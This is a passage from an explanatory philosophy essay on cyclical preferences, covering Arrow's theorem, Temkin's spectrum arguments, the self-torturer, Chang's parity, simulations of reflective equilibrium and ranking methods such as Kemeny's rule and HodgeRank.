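
1. Start with the rankings that produced her cycle. Two of her three values support each link, so any ranking she adopts must go against two of her values on some pair. Suppose she settles on bank, council, museum. She then puts the bank above the museum, although only pay supports that.
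2. By independence, she must put the bank above the museum whenever pay does and the other two values don't, wherever the council comes.
3. Now suppose pay ranks the jobs bank, museum, council, and the other two values both put the museum first. She puts the bank above the museum, by step 2, and the museum above the council, because all three values agree. By transitivity, she must put the bank above the council, even if commute and interest both favour the council.
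4. By independence again, the museum's position cannot affect how she ranks the other two. So whenever pay favours the bank over the council, she must too. Repeating the argument with the jobs in other roles shows that pay decides every pair, which makes it a dictator.

Any other ranking in step 1 would have given the same power to at least one of her values.

She could give up transitivity and keep the other four conditions. But Livson and Prokopenko show that some pattern of values would then put all her options into a single cycle, however many she had. If all seven of her job offers formed a cycle, each would lose to another and none would be best, whereas if only three did, a fourth might still beat them all.

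According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some people conclude from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. A pessimist might say the same about what one person wants, all things considered.

### Where do the weights come from?

The usual reply is that the woman knows more than how her values rank the jobs. She also knows roughly how much better one job is than another in each respect, and Arrow's conditions prevent her from using that knowledge. Suppose she gives each job marks out of ten:

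| | Pay | Commute | Interest | Total | Total with pay counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 8 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| Council | 6 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 22 |
| Museum | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 21 |

Each column of marks ranks the jobs exactly as before, but the totals replace her cycle with a ranking: museum, council, bank.

The difficulty with this reply is that the marks alone don't determine which total she should use. Counting pay twice, as in the last column, reverses the whole ranking. She needs to know how a point for pay compares with a point for interest. Economists faced the same problem when they tried to compare one voter's satisfaction with another's.

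She can't work out the weights from her three existing preferences, because no weights could produce a cycle from these marks. Her intuitions may give her only a range. With these marks, the museum comes first if a point for pay is worth less than 1.6 points for anything else, and the bank comes first if it is worth more. If she can say only that pay matters between one and two times as much as her other values, weighing removes her cycle but doesn't tell her which job is best.

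The philosopher Susan Hurley questioned step 3 of the proof, which requires the same jobs to be ranked by pay in a new order, as if a voter had changed her mind. But the bank pays £60,000, and a job there that paid less than the museum would be a different job. The facts about the options fix the rankings, so nobody needs a method that also works for rankings her values could never produce. Hurley's objection weakens the argument without defeating it, because some versions of the theorem need only one fixed set of rankings, provided the options are varied enough.

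Arrow's theorem therefore shows that the woman cannot rely on rankings alone to remove her cycle, but it does not prove that the cycle would survive reflection. To remove it by reflecting, she would also have to work out how much weight each value deserves, or conclude that one value always comes first.

### From torture to mosquito bites

Another kind of cycle can arise even when a person pays attention to the size of every difference. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he asks his audiences. The first is whether it is better to have a pain for some length of time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone prefers the shorter pain.

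For the second question, he asks people to imagine two very long lives. In one, they get fifteen mosquito bites a month and suffer two years of excruciating torture, which a pill then makes them forget. In the other, they get sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the sixteen bites, no matter how long the two lives are. Temkin estimates from informal polls of thousands of people that over 95 per cent give the usual answer to each question.

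The two answers conflict. To see why, take a series of 26 lives, each with fifteen bites a month in the background and one additional pain. From each life to the next, the pain gets slightly milder and lasts twice as long:

| Life | Additional pain | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excruciating torture | 2 years |
| 2 | Slightly milder | 4 years |
| 3 | Slightly milder again | 8 years |
| 10 | Still severe | 1,024 years |
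| 20 | Fairly mild | About 1 million years |
| 26 | One extra mosquito bite a month | About 67 million years |

People who give the usual answer to the first question think that each life is better than the next. If they also give the usual answer to the second, they think the last life is better than the first, so their judgements form a cycle of 26 lives. Philosophers call this a *spectrum argument*. The philosopher Stuart Rachels developed the first one in 1993.

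The number of steps has to be finite. If each step covered only half the remaining distance to a mild pain, the series would never reach it, as in Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* reports that Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve raised this objection against the general form of Rachels's and Temkin's argument. Fixing the number of lives in advance avoids the problem, and anyone who finds 25 steps too coarse can use a hundred. The argument also doesn't depend on people living for millions of years, since Temkin gives similar arguments about many people alive at the same time.

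Three claims clash here:

1. A pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer.
2. A very mild pain, however long it lasts, is better than a long period of agony.
3. "Better than" is transitive.

Temkin used to conclude that the third claim was false. He now says only that the three cannot all be true, and compares himself to a juggler with several precious balls who must let one fall but cannot decide which.

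### Which claim should go?

John Broome thinks the third claim cannot be false, because it follows from the meaning of "better". Just as "taller" means having more height, "better" means having more goodness, and nobody can be taller than someone who is taller than she is. If he is right, at least one of the judgements in the cycle is mistaken, so people have a reason to revise their judgements. But the meaning of "better" doesn't show which judgement is mistaken.

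His argument also applies less clearly to preferences, because "preferred to" is not the comparative form of an adjective. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, compare preference cycles with rock, paper, scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, and those rules are consistent. A cycle becomes contradictory only if we also assume transitivity.

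Temkin suggests that "better than" might not be transitive because the value of an outcome may depend on what one compares it with. For example, duration may matter most when two pains are almost equally intense, but intensity may matter most when one is torture and the other a mosquito bite. Handfield replies in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that this view gives very limited support to intransitivity. *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014) defends the more traditional view that an outcome's value depends only on its own features. It adds that Temkin's examples might instead lead us to doubt that there are facts about value independent of anyone's attitudes. Denying that such facts exist would answer Broome's question about what is really better, but it would not remove the cycle from anyone's preferences.

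Alastair Norcross and Michael Huemer would give up the second claim and accept that enough mild pain is worse than torture. Norcross points out that people already accept similar trades. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think the convenience to millions of drivers justifies the higher one. People may also be bad at imagining large numbers. One extra bite a month for 67 million years comes to about 805 million bites, or 1.1 million for each day of torture.

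Huemer has a more direct argument against the cycle. Suppose someone must suffer either the thirteen odd-numbered pains in the series or the thirteen even-numbered ones. She could turn the odd set into the even set by exchanging pain 1 for pain 2, pain 3 for pain 4, and so on, up to pain 25 for pain 26. Each exchange makes things worse, so the even set seems worse. But she could also exchange pain 1 for pain 26, pain 3 for pain 2, pain 5 for pain 4, and so on. Each of these exchanges makes things better, so the even set seems better. Anyone who keeps the cycle must deny that making every part of a set worse makes the whole set worse.

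Voorhoeve and Binmore's explanation addresses the first claim. They think people follow a rule like the one Tversky proposed for his lotteries. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity but very different in length, so people ignore intensity and decide by length. Voorhoeve and Binmore think a rational person who realised she had been comparing options this way would revise her preferences.

This would explain why people find each step so obvious. But the explanation may not fit everyone, because the lottery data suggest that most people with cycles were weighing small differences rather than ignoring them. The prediction about revision is also doubtful, since participants in Bonn who had adopted transitivity mostly dropped it or kept their cycles. Even if the habit explains the judgements, a person could look carefully at the small difference in intensity and still think that doubling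 the length of the pain matters more.

### The self-torturer

Unlike the steps in Temkin's series, those in Quinn's (1990) *The puzzle of the self-torturer* are too small to feel. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, describe a woman who wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. The device is off at setting 0. Each time she turns the dial up by one setting, she receives $100,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so the money seems well worth each turn. If she goes up 1,000 settings, she will have $100 million and be in such agony that she would return all the money to get back to 0. White (2017) agrees that she seems to have good reason to prefer the first setting to the last.

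Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy think repeated trials would give her evidence that some settings hurt more than the ones before them. Suppose she tries the settings many times in different orders, using descriptions such as "slightly painful" and "moderately painful". She describes the first and last settings differently, so her descriptions must change somewhere along the dial. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent of the time. She should treat that difference as evidence that the second setting hurts more. At some setting, the expected increase in pain from going further will outweigh another $100,000, and she should stop there.

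Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the example of a smoker. Suppose each cigarette has a one in 100,000 chance of causing cancer (an invented figure), regardless of how many she has smoked before. If she smokes 20 a day for 40 years, she will smoke 292,000 cigarettes and have a 95 per cent chance of cancer. She thinks no amount of smoking is worth that risk. But every cigarette gives her the same pleasure at the same tiny risk, so there is no tipping point to discover. Standard theory allows someone with stable preferences only to smoke always or never, yet it seems sensible to smoke a few and then stop.

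A fixed tipping point would also mean, oddly, that the self-torturer would have to refuse $100,000 for a single increase in pain that she couldn't feel. If it were irrational for her to move from one particular setting to the next, it would be irrational even if she could make only that one move.

She might instead plan to stop at setting 25 and stick to her plan. Michael Bratman defends this solution, arguing that if she abandons the plan, she can expect to continue to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why she should expect that. If setting 26 is also acceptable and she stops there, she has $100,000 more and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

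Their own solution starts from what they call *vague projects*, such as writing a book. No single afternoon determines whether the book gets written, so on any given afternoon the writer may reasonably prefer to read another newspaper article. But if she always acts on that preference, she will never write the book. In their view, rationality requires her to work often enough to finish it. On any particular afternoon, rationality permits her to work but does not require her to.

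The self-torturer likewise has the vague projects of making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. Rationality requires her to stop at a point where she achieves both, but not at any particular one. If she were offered only a single turn of the dial, she should take it. She can keep all her preferences between pairs of settings, and therefore her cycle, and still avoid the agony, but she has to accept that no setting is the best place to stop.

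Critics doubt that the self-torturer's projects are vague in the way the solution requires. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so that a little less pain is always a little better. If so, there is something to weigh at every step. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that the vague-projects argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. Elson also holds that it cannot succeed if it depends on the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, though removing enough grains clearly does. White finds both the plan-based answer and the vague-projects answer incomplete.

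Even if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the self-torturer has to decide which combinations of pain and money are acceptable. If she wanted as much money as possible and no pain at all, she would have to revise one of those aims. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that she may not be able to work out which one to revise by reasoning about means and ends.

### Two careers and an extra $1,000

Suppose a graduate is choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. She has learned all she can about both and thinks that neither would be better for her. If the two were equally good, another $1,000 a year for the lawyer should make law the better career, but it doesn't seem to. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses this *small-improvement argument* to show that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good.

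The obvious objection is that one career may be better, or the two exactly equal, without her knowing it. Chang first answers with an easier case. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It would be strange to tell the taster that one of the original drinks does taste better to her but she will never find out which.

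People have less authority over which career would be better for them. So Chang also imagines a committee that must decide which of two philosophers has shown more talent in her work so far. The members read all of both philosophers' work, argue at length, consult other experts and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang thinks their careful comparison is positive evidence for that conclusion, not just a failure to find the answer. The committee could still be wrong, but anyone who thinks there is a hidden ranking should explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

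Another possibility is that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, and that neither career is clearly better, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule this out. But she thinks the cases differ, because once we decide to call a man bald there is nothing left to find out, whereas the graduate who decides to call law better can still wonder how the two careers really compare.

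The graduate's judgements might seem to form a cycle, because law with the extra $1,000 is better than law without it, yet neither version is better or worse than philosophy. Whether they do depends on what "neither is better" means:

| Comparison | If it means a tie | If it means a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law or ordinary law | Better-paid law | Better-paid law |
| Ordinary law or philosophy | Equally good | Unranked |
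| Philosophy or better-paid law | Equally good | Unranked |
| Result | A cycle with one strict preference | No cycle |

In the last column, her only preference is for better-paid law over ordinary law, so transitivity does not require her to have any others. She could therefore finish reflecting with no contradictions and still have no full ranking. More reflection would not help, because there would be no mistake to correct.

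Chang goes further and argues that such careers are comparable, by a fourth relation she calls being *on a par*. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative either. Imagine a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, whom Chang names Talentlessi, with each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. A tiny change in one respect doesn't seem enough to make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

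This looks much like the heap argument, though Chang denies that it is one. She cares about the difference between parity and incomparability because she thinks people can justify a choice only between options they can compare. That difference doesn't matter for the graduate's list of preferences, which has a gap either way. Chang (2017) describes hard choices as those in which reasons don't determine which option to choose.

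Parity may also help with spectrum arguments. Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* applies it to arguments in which each step trades a small loss of quality for a large gain in quantity. In Temkin's series, some neighbouring lives would be on a par, instead of the earlier one being better, so the first life need not be better than the last. Similarly, better-paid law is on a par with philosophy, and philosophy with ordinary law, but that doesn't make better-paid law on a par with ordinary law. Parity would remove the cycle only if people withdrew their judgement about at least one step, and they may have no idea which.

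### The price of keeping a conflict

Preference gaps are the strongest candidates to survive full reflection. A gap requires only that a person's values have no exact rate of exchange, and someone who keeps the gap has incomplete preferences, but not inconsistent ones. Neither the graduate nor anyone choosing on her behalf can use her preferences to decide whether she should become a lawyer or a philosopher. She is also vulnerable to the milder kind of money pump.

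Keeping a cycle requires giving up more. As Livson and colleagues show, the woman with the job offers would have to give up transitivity, because together with her cycle it would commit her to preferring each of the three jobs to both of the others. For example, she prefers the bank to the council and the council to the museum, so transitivity would require her to prefer the bank to the museum, but she already prefers the museum to the bank.

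She would also lose an ordinary way of making decisions. Temkin describes a buyer who chooses among seven cars by comparing two, dropping the loser, and comparing the winner with the next. If her preferences form a cycle, the result of this method depends on which two jobs she compares first, because the job she leaves out always wins. If she starts with the bank and the council, the bank wins and then loses to the museum. If she starts with the council and the museum, she ends up with the bank, and if she starts with the museum and the bank, she ends up with the council.

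Her cycle might still disappear if she found weights she could believe in. The spectrum cycle is harder to remove, because people can know all the facts about the pains, weigh both intensity and length, and still make every judgement in the cycle. To become consistent, they would have to accept either that enough mosquito bites are worse than two years of torture, or that at some point in the series a slightly milder pain lasting twice as long is no worse than the pain before it. Most people in Temkin's audiences would find either claim very hard to believe.

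## Would reflection always end in the same place?

Suppose the woman with three job offers wants to get rid of her cycle. She decides to think hard about two of her three preferences, keep them if they survive, and infer the third. Where she ends up depends on which two she examines:

| Preferences she examines and keeps | Preference she infers | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bank over council, council over museum | Bank over museum | Bank, council, museum |
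| Council over museum, museum over bank | Council over bank | Council, museum, bank |
| Museum over bank, bank over council | Museum over council | Museum, bank, council |

Each ranking is consistent, and each inference follows from preferences that she has examined and still holds. Yet every job comes first in one ranking and last in another. She always loses the preference she leaves until last, even if she had no reason for choosing that order. A result that depends on the order of the steps is *path-dependent*.

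A more careful person would examine the third preference directly. If she still held it, her cycle would return. She could then consider all three together and give up the one she was least sure of. The order in which she had examined them would matter only if it had affected how sure she was. That is a real risk, since even professional philosophers judge a trolley case differently depending on which case they saw first.

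### Simulating one person's reflection

Nobody can make a person reflect, wipe her memory and start her again from the same place. Philosophers can do this with computer models of reflective equilibrium. In the model built by Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a topic is a pool of sentences linked by valid arguments. A person has *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a set of principles from the same pool. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory by three standards:

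- *Account*: how closely the consequences of the theory match her commitments
- *Systematicity*: how much follows from how few principles
- *Faithfulness*: how many of her original commitments she has kept

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one:

score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness.

The standards often conflict. A theory with a separate principle for every commitment would fit perfectly but explain nothing, while a simple theory may require her to give up some of her initial views. The model finds the best-scoring theory for her current commitments, then the best-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This process always stops, because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite. Real people have no such guarantee and might keep changing their minds as they return to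 old arguments.

One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples uses seven sentences without any content, but it is easier to follow with some added. Suppose a man is considering two principles, "put family first" and "put your career first". He starts with five commitments, which are consistent with one another, but neither principle fits them all:

| Starting commitment | If he puts family first | If he puts his career first |
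|---|---|---|
| Phone his parents every week | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Never work at weekends | Keeps it | Reverses it |
| Have some savings | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Accept a posting abroad | Reverses it | Keeps it |
| Take evening classes | Drops it | Keeps it |

Either way, he keeps three commitments, reverses one and has no view on another. The two outcomes tie for the best score. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the model first adopts the equivalent of "career first" plus a separate principle about phoning his parents. It then drops the separate principle for simplicity, and later drops the corresponding commitment too. But "family first" plus a principle about evening classes would have scored just as well at the first step, and the model chose between the two combinations at random. If the man had started out against a posting abroad, "family first" would have been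 the only best outcome.

### How often do the simulations agree?

Freivogel (2023) used this model in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* to find out how common such ties are. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences, and two random sets of starting commitments for each. Whenever the model reached a tie, he followed every branch. He counted only *full* equilibria, which have the best possible score and a theory whose consequences match the commitments exactly.

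Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77 per cent) led to only one. In the other 23 per cent, two people with the same starting views, arguments and standards could reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

Agreement between two people was much rarer. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of people who faced the same arguments from different starting points and could each reach only one full equilibrium. The two people reached the same equilibrium in 648 pairs (27 per cent). So even if each person's reflection could end in only one place, that place might differ from person to person.

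The 77 per cent figure probably overstates how well real reflection would do. It excludes almost half of the starting points because they led to no full equilibrium. Ties are also the only source of path dependence in the model, because the simulated person considers all seven sentences at once and so the order in which she thinks about them cannot matter. Freivogel notes that a realistic topic could easily involve more than a hundred sentences and many more ties, and he sees little hope that people would do better than the model.

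He also varied the weights:

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | One person has a single destination | Two people reach the same one | Two people's views are compatible at the start | And at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 (main study) | 77% | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% | 30% |
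| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% | 23% |

Two people's views are compatible if combining them produces no contradiction. Reflection made compatibility more common with every set of weights, especially when systematicity had the most weight. Freivogel thinks this is because few theories are both simple and far-reaching, so people who want such a theory have fewer to choose from. They may agree only because they share a taste for simplicity, so their agreement is not evidence that the theory is right. In the main study, 17 per cent of the pairs that started with compatible views had incompatible ones after reflection, usually because each person chose a simple theory that contradicted the other's.

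In a second set of simulations, Freivogel tried every possible set of starting commitments for 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 of the 2,186 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only about 22 different ones. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views, but it did not settle any question for everyone, because for every sentence in all 30 cases, at least one equilibrium included it and another included its negation. A person with a fixed starting point had much less freedom. The same starting commitments could lead to both answers on every question in only eight of 30,879 simulations.

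Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view. The philosopher Michael DePaul had similarly expected people to converge on a small number of significantly different moral outlooks.

Later work makes it harder to state a general rate of convergence. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compares four versions of the model, including two that change only one commitment at a time. Its chapter *General Ensemble Properties* reports that 58 per cent of set-ups had more than one best-scoring outcome. This is compatible with the earlier 23 per cent because it covers many more combinations of weights and includes outcomes that are not full equilibria or that the simulated person might never reach. The versions that changed one commitment at a time encountered more ties, although many of the branches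 ended in the same place. The results depended so much on the details that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which version works best.

### One case at a time

People rarely have all their judgements in mind at once. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a model in which each person encounters cases one by one. A case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a principle is a typical case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it.

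Suppose a woman is working out which lies are acceptable, and she classifies lies by four features, namely whether they are kindly meant, trivial, harmless and told to a friend. Her typical acceptable lie is kind, trivial, harmless and told to a stranger. Her principle is to accept any lie that differs from this one in at most one feature and reject the rest. She then considers telling a friend she is busy to get out of a dull evening. This lie is trivial and harmless, but it differs in two features because it is self-serving and told to a friend. Her principle therefore forbids it, even though it seems fine to her.

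She could ignore her intuition, put the case off, loosen the limit or change her typical case. If she changes the typical case, she has two equally small ways to do it:

| New typical case | Getting out of a dull evening | Telling a stranger on a train that she is a surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Self-serving, trivial, harmless, to a stranger | Accept | Accept |
| Kind, trivial, harmless, to a friend | Accept | Reject |

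The surgeon lie is self-serving, harmless and told to a stranger, but not trivial. If she has no intuition about it, she judges it by her principle, which depends on an arbitrary choice she made in the previous case.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran this model with groups of ten people who did not talk to one another. With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, leaving aside those that accept or reject everything, so two people choosing at random would match less than 1 per cent of the time. When the members of a group shared little, they reached almost ten different equilibria on average. They agreed more often if they started with the same principle, considered the cases in the same order, and had the same priorities and habits for dealing with clashes. But even people with the same starting principle, intuitions and order of cases, who were in effect one person reflecting ten times,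 could reach different equilibria.

People with more intuitions diverged more, because each intuition could clash with a principle and force another choice. They diverged less when they adjusted the limit than when they changed the typical case, because there were fewer ways to adjust the limit.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter describe their assumptions as favourable to reflective equilibrium, because every person in the model is certain to reach one. But they also assume that a person can never reconsider a case she has accepted or rejected, which makes the effects of early arbitrary choices permanent. Someone who could go back to the surgeon lie might reverse her verdict after noticing that it depended on an arbitrary choice. The model therefore shows how small choices can accumulate, but probably exaggerates how long their effects would last.

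### Which ideal self?

Both models specify in advance what counts as good reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what happens without such a specification. He challenges the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. He had leaned towards this view, but he argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and that they may lead to different values.

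Someone has to decide what information the ideal self gets. The woman with the job offers could read about the three jobs or spend a year in each. The order in which she tried them could matter too, because the museum salary may feel generous after years as a student but small after a year at the bank. It is also unclear which parts of her should change. A more patient version of her might not mind the long commute, and a more ambitious one might mind the low salary more. Her fear of being poor could be a distortion to remove or part of what makes the choice hers.

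She cannot choose the idealisation that leads to the right values, since on this view values are right only because idealisation leads to them. She might rely on her present opinions about how to reflect, but those may be vague or contradictory, and Carlsmith asks why they should have more authority than her present opinions about the jobs. He allows that the problem would be less serious if human psychology led all reasonable forms of reflection to the same values, but he considers that a strong empirical assumption.

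David Sobel raised a related difficulty in 1994 for theories that appeal to a fully informed adviser. To compare several lives, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. If he lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how he experienced the later ones. If he forgot each life before starting the next and got all his memories back at the end, he would have to make sense of a set of memories that no human being has ever had. Either way, it is unclear why his verdict should count as the actual person's considered view.

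L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why gathering information can change the person seeking it. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and some also change what they care about most. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. She argues that people cannot know what being a parent will be like for them until the child is born, and that they may then judge it by new values.

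Suppose a man could reflect in two ways, one that includes raising a child and one that does not. He might end up glad of his life in either case. The father has known life with and without children, but that is not enough to make him the better judge. A heroin addict has also known life with and without heroin, and few people would let him settle whether heroin is worth taking. To decide which version of the man to trust, we would need to know whether raising a child had improved his judgement or just changed it.

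Many decisions don't raise this problem. The woman doesn't need to spend years at the bank to learn that the journey takes 80 minutes, and people who have worked there can tell her a good deal about the rest. Paul's argument is most relevant to choices that would change the standards a person uses to judge them.

### Reasons to expect convergence

The simplest reason to expect reflection to end in the same place is that everyone lives in the same world. Anyone who wants the diamond in Yudkowsky's example will choose box B once they learn the diamond is there, however they learn it. People also share many errors, such as ignoring a dominated lottery's defects or starting an estimate from the largest number on the page. Correcting these errors should bring their conclusions closer together. But the arguments in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment reduced only the kind of violation that nobody defends,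 so correcting errors may increase agreement only on questions where one side has no good reasons.

Derek Parfit thought that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. In *On What Matters* (2011), he also argued that the best versions of three moral theories support the same principles, and compared the three traditions to people "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

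Parfit's critics reply that he had to revise the theories considerably before they converged, and that many consequentialists judge each act by its own results and reject his rule-based version. Smith's imagined utilitarian and contractualist, who never agree however long they reflect, illustrate what would happen if Parfit were wrong. Parfit's argument is also about morality, which presumably allows the woman to take any of her three jobs, so she could accept everything he says and still have three possible rankings.

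Different routes may agree on most questions but still disagree on the one a person needs to answer. Suppose the woman had seven job offers and only her top three formed a cycle. Every route would rank the other four jobs in the same order below the top three, so the routes would agree on 18 of the 21 pairs. But the other three pairs would determine which job she took.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that future societies will come to agree on what is good and act on it. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, they may be too strange to motivate people. If there are none, people with different starting points are unlikely to reach the same highly specific values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more plausible that people will partly agree and then trade, with each group getting more of what it cares about most. They warn that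 threats and extortion could undo the gains.

This argument is about agreement between people, and it leaves open whether one person would reach the same conclusion however she reflected. The woman's possible future selves have more in common than the people in the argument do, because they all start with her values. But her possible selves can't bargain as people who disagree can, because only one of them will ever exist. If she chooses the bank after reflecting, the self who would have chosen the museum won't exist to object.

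### How to tell the difference

Disagreement between thoughtful people is weak evidence of path dependence, because they may have started with different values or known different facts. A better test would give people the same starting preferences and vary the route. Suppose researchers found 300 people with the woman's cycle and assigned them at random to three groups, each of which examined a different preference last. The two hypotheses would predict different shares of people putting the bank first (the figure of 40 per cent is invented):

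| Preference examined last | If the order decides | If each person has one destination |
|---|---|---|
| Museum over bank | Nearly everyone | About 40% |
| Bank over council | Hardly anyone | About 40% |
| Council over museum | Hardly anyone | About 40% |

To test for path dependence, the researchers would need to let everyone examine the remaining preference, hear the arguments the other groups had heard, and answer again some months later, because a difference between the groups on the first day might only mean that people had not finished reflecting. If the groups still differed after these steps, the order would have affected their final answers. If the difference disappeared, the order would have affected only how quickly people reached those answers.

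Kahneman's informal questions about theatre tickets are a small-scale example of convergence, since people tended to end with the same answer whichever question came first. In the trolley cases, however, the order still affected participants' answers after they had seen both versions.

Equal shares in the three groups would not prove convergence either, because the groups would still look alike on average if each person were settling a tie at random, as the simulated man might when choosing between family and career. To detect this, researchers would have to take the same people through the question again by a different route after they had forgotten their first answer, which is much easier with lotteries than with job offers.

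## How can a consistent ranking be built from an inconsistent one?

If reflection might leave a person with several possible rankings, she could instead use a formula to compute a ranking from her choices. Economists and statisticians have devised many such formulas, which can produce different rankings even for three options.

Suppose a student chooses 100 times from each pair of three lotteries, A, B and C. The *margin* for a pair is the share of choices that went to the lottery chosen more often minus the share that went to the other.

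| Pair | Choices | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 65, B 35 | 0.3 for A |
| B or C | B 95, C 5 | 0.9 for B |
| C or A | C 60, A 40 | 0.2 for C |

Going by majorities, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the percentages are accurate, neither of the two simplest explanations that assume consistent rankings fits. If she had one fixed ranking and made mistakes less than half the time, the majorities would not form a cycle. Nor could she just be switching between consistent rankings, because her percentages would then satisfy the triangle inequality, and 0.65 + 0.95 − 0.40 = 1.20 exceeds its limit of 1.

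### Overruling as few choices as possible

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. The ranking A, B, C contradicts the 35 choices of B over A, the 5 of C over B and the 60 of C over A.

| Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A | Choices contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 | 5 | 60 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 65 | 5 | 40 | 110 |
| B, A, C | 65 | 5 | 60 | 130 |
| C, A, B | 35 | 95 | 40 | 170 |
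| A, C, B | 35 | 95 | 60 | 190 |
| C, B, A | 65 | 95 | 40 | 200 |

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking A, B, C, which keeps two of her majority preferences and reverses C over A, the one with the smallest margin. When three options form a cycle, the rule always reverses the preference with the smallest margin.

This makes sense if the choices that don't fit are errors. But accepting the result means believing that the student was wrong 60 times out of 100 when she chose between C and A. The result is also fragile. If she had chosen C over A 66 times instead of 60, the best ranking would have been B, C, A, with A last instead of first. A difference of six choices in a hundred could easily be due to chance.

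The *swaps index* is similar to Kemeny's rule but also works for menus of more than two options. For each choice, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, count how many options on the menu a ranking places above the one the person chose. If the ranking is A, B, C and all three are available, choosing C counts as two swaps and choosing B counts as one. They then select the ranking with the fewest total swaps. An older measure counts only how many choices would have to be discarded to make the rest consistent, so it treats choosing the second-best option as being as serious as choosing the worst.

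When every menu is a pair, each choice requires at most one swap, so the student's best ranking is again A, B, C. But the total number of swaps depends on how often she faced each pair, so the experimenter's schedule can determine which lottery ranks first. Suppose the percentages were the same but she had chosen between C and A 160 times, picking C in 96 of them. The ranking A, B, C would now need 136 swaps and B, C, A only 134, so B would rank first instead of A.

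Apesteguia and Ballester show that their method recovers a person's true preferences under a wide range of models in which she makes mistakes. Lu (2023), who extends the index to consumer spending, finds that this result requires a monotonicity condition, which some models of behaviour satisfy and others violate. For choices between two options, the natural version of this condition is that she picks the better one at least half the time. No ranking of A, B and C meets it here, because every ranking contradicts at least one of her majority choices. The result therefore doesn't cover someone whose usual choices, and not just her occasional mistakes, form a cycle.

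### Giving each option a score

Kemeny's rule counts the choices that a ranking contradicts. Another approach treats the margins as measurements of how strongly the student prefers one lottery to another. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed a method for doing this, now known as HodgeRank, for large datasets such as film ratings. HodgeRank gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the margins as closely as possible.

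If the scores are *a*, *b* and *c*, the method minimises

(a − b − 0.3)² + (b − c − 0.9)² + (c − a − 0.2)².

At the minimum, a small change in *a* makes no difference to the total, which gives 2a − b − c = 0.3 − 0.2. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can let the three add up to zero. Then −b − c equals *a*, and 3a = 0.1. The same steps work for the other two:

- a = (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.03
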